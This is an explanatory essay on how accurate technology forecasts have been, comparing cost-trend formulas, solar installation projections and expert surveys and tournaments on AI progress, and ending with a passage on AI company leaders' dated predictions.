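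The history of AI gives some support to his prediction that people would keep disagreeing about the signs. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that various people once expected to show that AGI was close. AI systems reached all of them, but there was still no general agreement that AGI was close. The page gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and experts still disagreed about how close AGI was.

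## Do trend lines beat expert judgement over a few years?

Fye and colleagues mostly compared trend-line forecasts of some events with expert forecasts of others. Technology costs allow a fairer test, because a formula and an expert can forecast the price of the same product for the same year.

### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law originally described computer chips. Researchers have since turned it into a rule for any technology, which is that its cost falls by the same percentage every year:

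cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year, and something that costs $100 today will cost about $61 in five years.

Wright's law is older. Our World in Data's *Learning curve* traces it to 1936, when the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on how much an industry has produced so far. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the formula:

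cost per unit = a × X^b

X is the total number of units made to date, a is the cost of the first one, and b is a negative number. Every time total production doubles, the cost falls by the same share, 1 − 2^b, known as the learning rate. For electric truck batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* puts the learning rate at 28%, which makes b about −0.47.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast whenever production grows at a steady rate. Battery production has grown by about 60% a year, so total production doubles roughly every 18 months and Wright's law implies that costs fall by about 20% a year. If growth in total production slowed to 20% a year, a forecaster using Moore's law would still expect costs to fall by 20% a year, while one using Wright's law would expect about 8%.

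Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each rule to the data available at a past date, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came close, probably because total production had grown at a roughly steady rate in almost every case. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

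The test also favored Wright's law by using the actual production figures for the later years, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two rules' errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size.

### How the error grows

A single forecast price is of little use without some idea of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

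log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. A forecaster who fits a fixed line through the data would instead expect the price to return to that line.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ as the average yearly change over the past m years, and the shocks have a standard deviation of s. In the simplest version, the error of a forecast t years ahead has this variance:

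s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term, t, comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from the error in the estimate of μ, which affects every year of the forecast. Using a longer history can reduce this error.

If s is 0.15 and m is 10, the variance at three years is 0.0225 × 3.9, or about 0.088, and its square root is 0.296. Because the calculation uses logarithms, this corresponds to a factor of e^0.296, or about 1.34. The actual cost should lie between the forecast divided by 1.34 and the forecast multiplied by 1.34 roughly two times in three. At ten years the factor is 1.96. The table applies these figures to a product that costs $100 today, with μ at −0.10. Farmer and Lafond estimated the same μ and s for solar panels.

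| Years ahead | Error factor | Central forecast | Range for about two in three outcomes | Chance that the cost has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | $90 | $77–106 | 74% |
| 3 | 1.34 | $74 | $55–100 | 84% |
| 5 | 1.51 | $61 | $40–91 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.96 | $37 | $19–72 | 93% |

Over one year, the typical shock to a product's price is larger than the trend. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that the product will be cheaper in ten years than that it will be cheaper next year, even though the price in ten years is much less certain.

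In the historical data, the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because similar shocks tend to occur in consecutive years. For example, a year of unusually slow progress often precedes another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying part of each year's shock into the next, and a share of 0.63 fit the data best. In the example above, this raises the error factor from 1.34 to 1.45 at three years and from 1.96 to 2.44 at ten.

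They tested the method with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of past data. For horizons up to 11 years, they found no significant tendency to forecast progress too early or too late. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Fast-improving technologies were also the hardest to predict. Of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing had the fastest fall in cost and the largest shocks, with an s of 0.83. With ten years of data, even the simple formula gives an error factor of about 5 for a forecast of its cost three years ahead.

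Their solar forecast started from $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their figures imply about $0.22 in 2026, with a two-in-three chance of a price between roughly $0.09 and $0.53. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives autumn prices of €0.114 per watt for one common type of panel in Europe and $0.385 for panels in the United States. Both are within the range, although correcting for inflation would put the European price near the bottom. A formula for the panel's cost can't predict the threefold gap between the two markets, which is due in large part to trade policy.

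### Models against experts

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, studied six energy technologies for which researchers had already asked experts to forecast costs and state their uncertainty. They used four models based on Moore's or Wright's law to make forecasts starting from past years, then compared the experts' and the models' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

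The models did better than the experts. Their 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six. The models extrapolated past rates of progress, and actual progress was faster.

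The six technologies are weaker evidence than they seem, because policy and growing demand were pushing down costs across the energy sector and the forecasters may have made the same mistake for all six. Meng and colleagues warned against concluding that models are better in most cases. The result on uncertainty may be more useful to planners, who can prepare for a wide range of prices but not for a price that experts have almost ruled out.

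Expert forecasts of battery prices were far too pessimistic. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The price reached that level in 2024. The paper's own forecast of $27 in 2050 is also cautious, because it requires only four more doublings of total production, which would take about six years at the recent growth rate.

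Experts can also be too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond noted that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

A new technology often has too little production history for a trend line. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out that the technology's learning rate may be impossible to measure, and that forecasts can differ greatly even with the same learning rate. For example, they depend on whether a factory in one country benefits from experience gained in another.

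Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be adapted for each customer. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. Those costs were already known, so the method still needs to be tested on future costs.

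### The solar plateau that kept moving

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, underestimated growth in solar installations for years. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of the long-range projections in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Each edition showed yearly installations staying near their latest level. Installations then grew, and the next edition showed them staying near the new, higher level.

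In effect, the agency forecast no change in a quantity that was growing quickly. The projections came from a scenario based on governments' announced policies, but even the IEA's most ambitious scenarios since 1993 vastly underestimated solar power, as pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports. It would therefore be a weak defence for the IEA to say that it was not predicting what governments would do next.

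Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2019 the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts (GW) through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The industry passed that level in 2020. Figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe, reported in PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*, imply about 593 GW in 2024, nearly five times the forecast.

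Forecasts for the following year could be badly wrong too. In May 2020 the IEA expected the pandemic to hit renewable energy hard. A year later it raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40%, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*.

Fear of ridicule may be one reason forecasters underestimate falls in cost. Gambhir, an expert interviewed for Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, said that people "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast.

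Growth stopped in 2026. The energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated on 30 November that the world would install 556 GW of solar power that year, down from 655 GW in 2025. China had replaced fixed payments for solar power with competitive auctions in June 2025. Midday electricity prices then collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar power, and developers put off projects. BloombergNEF observed that after nearly two decades of underestimates, "the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic".

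The table compares forecasts for 2026 that people made, or could have made, in late 2025. The IEA's figure comes from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, and the trend uses SolarPower Europe's growth rate for 2025.

| Forecast for 2026 | Installations | Compared with the latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trend (another year of 12% growth) | About 730 GW | About 180 GW too high |
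| No change from 2025 | 655 GW | 99 GW too high |
| BloombergNEF, December 2025 | 649 GW | 93 GW too high |
| IEA, late 2025 | "Over 500 GW" | About right |

This time the experts beat the trend line, and the IEA did best. Its latest estimate for the year is 547 GW, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The IEA may have understood what China's reform would do, since the reform came months before the forecast. But an organisation that keeps predicting a plateau will eventually be right, and one success can't show which explanation is correct.

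The size of the errors is uncertain because estimates of how much solar capacity the world installed in 2025 differ. The IEA first counted 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and now uses 634 GW. SolarPower Europe's figure is 664 GW.

Costs kept falling even after installations stopped growing. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports that the cost of building large solar plants fell in 2025 for the fifteenth year. Costs depend mostly on manufacturers and builders, while installations also depend on electricity prices, grids and governments. A long record of falling costs is therefore a poor reason to expect adoption to grow as steadily.

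The latest forecasts again show annual solar installations levelling off. The IEA expects 632 GW of new solar power in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, both close to their figures for 2025.

### Where trend lines fail

Tests of trend lines mostly use technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of cost and production figures, so they could not have included a product like the Picturephone, which AT&T withdrew after three years. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, but a forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to exclude nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges are therefore probably too narrow for a technology at the start of its commercial life.

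Trends also change speed. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and later every two years. Sequencing costs, by contrast, began to fall faster after 2007. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into space has followed Wright's law closely, but with faster progress since about 2010. It forecasts a fall from roughly $3,800 per kilogram today to $1,600 by the end of the decade. The forecast depends on the faster rate lasting and on the amount of cargo continuing to grow by 13.3% a year.

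The same problem affects forecasts of AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long human experts take to do various tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the model's "time horizon". From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's revised figures show growth of about tenfold a year from 2024 onwards, instead of 3.3-fold.

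In early 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The older trend gives about 16 hours by the end of the year, and the faster one gives about 50. Both are reasonable extrapolations of the same kind of data, but they differ by a factor of three after one year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecaster's attempt to choose between them. The forecaster used judgement to set a median of 24 hours, a little above the older trend, but within about a month considered even that too low.

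In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI also found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. Models trained to reason at length before answering had improved two to three times as fast as others. A forecaster using data from before those models would have been too pessimistic.

METR's trend may look regular partly because of how METR calculates it. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the fitted curve turns almost any small gain in the number of tasks solved into steady exponential growth. METR also tends to measure models that it expects to set a new record. If this criticism is right, the trend could continue smoothly even if AI systems were not becoming useful for longer work at the same rate.

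Trend lines help least in predicting events that no measured quantity tracks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Even a good measure may not show when an event will happen. In 2012 Google knew how far its cars drove between interventions and could have extended that trend for years, but nobody knew how long that distance had to be before Google could remove the driver.

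## How accurate have expert panels and tournaments been about AI?

Researchers have asked experts when AI will be able to do things like fold laundry or write a good school essay, because no trend line shows this. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed people who had published at two leading AI conferences. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and 352 people replied, about one in five of those she contacted.

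### The same questions in 2016 and 2022

For each milestone, respondents named the year by which they thought AI had an even chance of reaching it. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023 and judged them about right. He counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later or were overdue. His own table shows seven or eight in the later group, but the errors were still fairly balanced. The only outcome outside the range the experts had been 90% sure of was AI's failure to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

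In the summer of 2022 Grace repeated the survey with the same wording. This time 738 people replied, and about 6% of them had taken part before. The table lists some of the median forecasts from both surveys, with Alexander's view of when AI reached each milestone.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
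| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a history essay for a high school class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
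| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all of them before the dates forecast in 2022. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Grace had kept the list unchanged, so it included some milestones that AI had already reached when the survey went out, such as the one on poker. Respondents may have suspected a trick or misread those questions. Neither explanation applies to the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected these to take between four and ten years, so the delay ratios are between about 0.03 and 0.06.

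The experts were also poor at ranking the milestones by difficulty. The order in which they expected AI to reach them correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. In both surveys, they expected *Angry Birds* to be among the first milestones reached.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and picked a number of years that sounded sensible. He mentions Platt's law, a joke that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Between the surveys, respondents' dates would have moved back six years if they had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had stuck to their original dates. The median shift was three years. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because "about six years" happened to be a good answer for many tasks in 2016 and a bad one in 2022.

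The 2016 answers already varied with the wording of the question. Respondents who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median of 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. Wording made less difference to answers about the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad, though consistent answers can still be wrong. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median in 2023 was 5% for every version of that question except one, for which it was 10%.

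*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who work on AI may be too optimistic about it, a common worry about such surveys. If respondents had this bias in 2022, something stronger outweighed it.

Regular forecasters did better than chance on AI, though not as well as on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, by 0.88 points on the AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. AI may be harder to predict, or the site may have asked harder questions about it.

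### The 2022 tournament

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants were experts on these subjects and superforecasters, who were selected for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The organisers wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether those who were good at short-range questions held different views about the distant future.

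By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

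| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' gives 0.84 (1 is the worst possible). One bad miss is weak evidence about calibration, but there were four, all in the same direction. The four results were far from independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. It is therefore fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about the speed of AI progress, and that the superforecasters' mistake was larger. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about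 1 in 500 by the experts'.

Forecasters in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 600,000. The machines captured about 10,000.

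The experts expected faster progress in both fields than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology in their own fields. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, though, so this is only a guess.

Forecasters expected too much of carbon capture, but they were much too pessimistic about the cost of solar panels and batteries, which factories were already producing in huge numbers. The carbon capture industry still consisted of a few small plants, and reaching the size forecasters expected meant building many more and finding someone to pay for them. By contrast, an AI company can raise the best score on a benchmark by releasing one model.

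Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat either of two simple rules: predict no change, or predict that the current trend will continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

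The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat the trend forecast. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction by 2100, so the results give little help in deciding whose long-range warnings to trust.

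### A survey about 2025

The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Midway through, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored much higher than earlier models in programming and mathematics. The table compares the median forecasts with the results Epoch AI published after the year ended. On RE-Bench, 0 is the starting program's performance and 1 is a human expert's. The other scores are percentages of tasks solved.

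| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

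These are good forecasts. The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. It beat a forecast of no change on all five, though only narrowly on SWE-Bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change from o3's score would have missed by 9.

The near-perfect accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast depends on when people answered. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that people who answered before o3 was announced gave a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, which o3 passed within a few weeks. Later respondents knew about o3 and raised the overall median to 40%.

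The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI read some respondents' explanations and found two likely causes. Many respondents had described the benchmark as hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others had thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, which might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

Respondents did less well on questions beyond benchmarks. OpenAI rated the dangers of its own models in several areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. This gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone by. Many respondents had not expected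 a model to give useful help with such weapons to people with only basic training. (OpenAI dropped a fourth rating, for persuasion, so nobody could score that question.)

Survey respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. Epoch AI put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from that higher figure. Tripling from it would have given only $19.2 billion.

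However, they overestimated public concern. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Some of those who gave much higher numbers expected a sudden rise in concern about jobs and AI safety.

AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and the social network X. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were probably more confident of rapid progress than almost any other group would have been, yet they expected only about half the actual revenue.

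The short horizon and the fresh information from o3 probably contributed more to their success with benchmarks than this confidence did. If confidence were the main reason, respondents who expected human-level machines sooner should have done better in a year of fast progress. Those who expected them after 2030 were slightly more accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant.

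### A panel that answers every month

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, and asks members of the public the same questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of the answers with results up to October 2026. He had joined the panel in August 2025, so he could include his own forecasts.

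| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% for most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% (median expert) | As above |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
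| Share of work done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | About $100 billion by July 2026 |

LEAP's forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. Todd's forecast of a 32% score for the end of 2026 was higher than most, yet AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025. About seven months before Todd joined the panel, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. The two surveys may have given people different starting scores, but LEAP's members had more recent evidence and still expected less progress over a longer period.

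In November and December 2025, experts forecast how AI would score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached the score they had forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The result is less dramatic than it looks in percentages, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in all. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems. By either figure, AI had passed the experts' 2026 forecast, equivalent to about two problems, before that year began.

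The question about task length used METR's tests but required the model to succeed 80% of the time, instead of the usual 50%. Panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that this was already within the range of median forecasts for the end of the year, 3 to 4 hours.

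Those medians almost exactly match the older METR trend. If the record doubles every seven months, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.4 hours by the end of December. At the faster rate of tenfold growth a year, it becomes about 7.5 hours. The panel's longer-range forecasts were more cautious than either trend. The slower trend reaches eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

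Use of AI at work is the panel's best-scored adoption question. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, which implied almost no growth in the first few months, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Use would now have to grow by about 26% a year to reach 18% by the end of 2030. That looks cautious compared with recent growth, although adoption in companies could slow as the easy uses run out.

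#### Revising the revenue figures

The revenue result needs checking, because companies count their sales differently. In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the figure should have been about $50 billion. The higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts its own partner sales.

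Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue that September at around $65 billion. Adding $50 billion for OpenAI gives $115 billion, well above the superforecasters' $90 billion. A stricter comparison would reduce Anthropic's figure as well. If it fell by the same proportion as OpenAI's, Anthropic would have about $46 billion and the two companies $96 billion, still slightly above the forecast with three months to go. Anthropic may sell a larger share through partners than OpenAI does, in which case the stricter total could fall below $90 billion. The correction applies to a September 2026 figure, so it doesn't change the AI Digest result for 2025.

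The panel underestimated what AI could do and how much companies would sell, but Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The panel's short-range forecasts of the wider economic impact have held up so far. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this stage.

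#### What the panel changed in May 2026

The spring 2026 survey repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. The scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

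In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but by May 2026 they expected equally fast or faster progress on some questions. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Both dates are conditional on it arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in their occupations.

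Three quarters of the people who answered both surveys stayed within one level of their first answer on Silver's scale. The forecasts are about impact in 2040, so it is too early to say whether the revision was large enough.

The medians also hide much disagreement. A quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. Japan's Delphi surveys had the same weakness. Some results may be hard to interpret even in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. One reader objected that this seriously misreported the answers.

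### The unsolved problem in mathematics

AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An American foundation offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the surveys. The median answer in October 2023 was that it would take 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, and in December 2024 it was about 2054, according to Todd.

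The surveys had large samples of people who knew the field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and took steps to check whether those who replied differed from those who didn't. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

In September 2026 OpenAI published its models' solution to one of the prize problems, a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down and give infinite speeds. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The table includes forecasts for an easier milestone, proving a new theorem good enough for a top mathematics journal, which AI had reached by 2026.

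| Survey | Milestone | Median forecast | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Publishable theorem | 2066 | 0.2 at most |
| 2022 | Publishable theorem | 2037 | 0.27 at most |
| 2023 | Publishable theorem | 2045 | 0.14 at most |
| 2023 | Problem of Millennium Prize rank | 2050 | 0.11 |
| 2024 | Problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 | 0.06 |

The event came within two years of the last of these forecasts, though none of them was short-range. The ratios also change how accurate the 2016 survey looks. Its forecasts seemed balanced in 2023 because the mathematical milestones were still decades from their expected dates, and nobody could yet tell how wrong those forecasts were.

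Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers became more optimistic about AI in general, and their median date for machines that could do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet their estimate for the great unsolved problems rose from 27 years in 2023 to about 30 in 2024. The difference may be chance, but 30 years is also what Platt's law would predict from people without a definite view.

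Part of the mistake may have been imagining AI solving one particular problem, when the milestone required solving only one of several. If AI had an independent 5% chance of solving each of the six remaining prize problems by some date, it would have a 26% chance of solving at least one. Under the survey's wording, solving another problem of similar standing would also count.

Most AI researchers are not specialists in fluid equations, either, so they were unlikely to know which problem was closest to a solution. Quanta Magazine describes a 2013 result suggesting that a simpler set of equations, for fluids without friction, could break down inside a cylinder whose two halves start out spinning in opposite directions. Further work, including a 2019 paper, led mathematicians to suspect that the Navier–Stokes equations might break down too. The prize problem was harder because it concerns fluid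 in unlimited space, with no cylinder wall.

Forecasters who gave probabilities had at least allowed for an early solution. LEAP's median expert put the chance that AI would solve a prize problem, or help substantially, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. On Metaculus, 230 people had given a combined 38% chance that AI would solve the next prize problem, but their forecast did not cover timing (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*).

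Another question on the site did, but only 14 people answered it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) shows a median of December 2033 and a 39% chance of a date before 2030. It also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so OpenAI's announcement alone could not settle it.

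## How accurate have AI company leaders and other individual forecasters been?

Expert panels mostly underestimated AI progress. Heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it in their best-known predictions with specific dates, although several of those predictions came true only months late. These leaders know about models that outsiders haven't seen, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

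### Amodei, Altman and Musk

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant, and people who repeat the second forecast often drop the "may".

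The six months ended in September 2025. About a month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around half of the code Anthropic's engineers merged, or accepted into shared projects. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would have been closer to 90% if it included scripts that are run once and thrown away. Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether that meant all of the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams".

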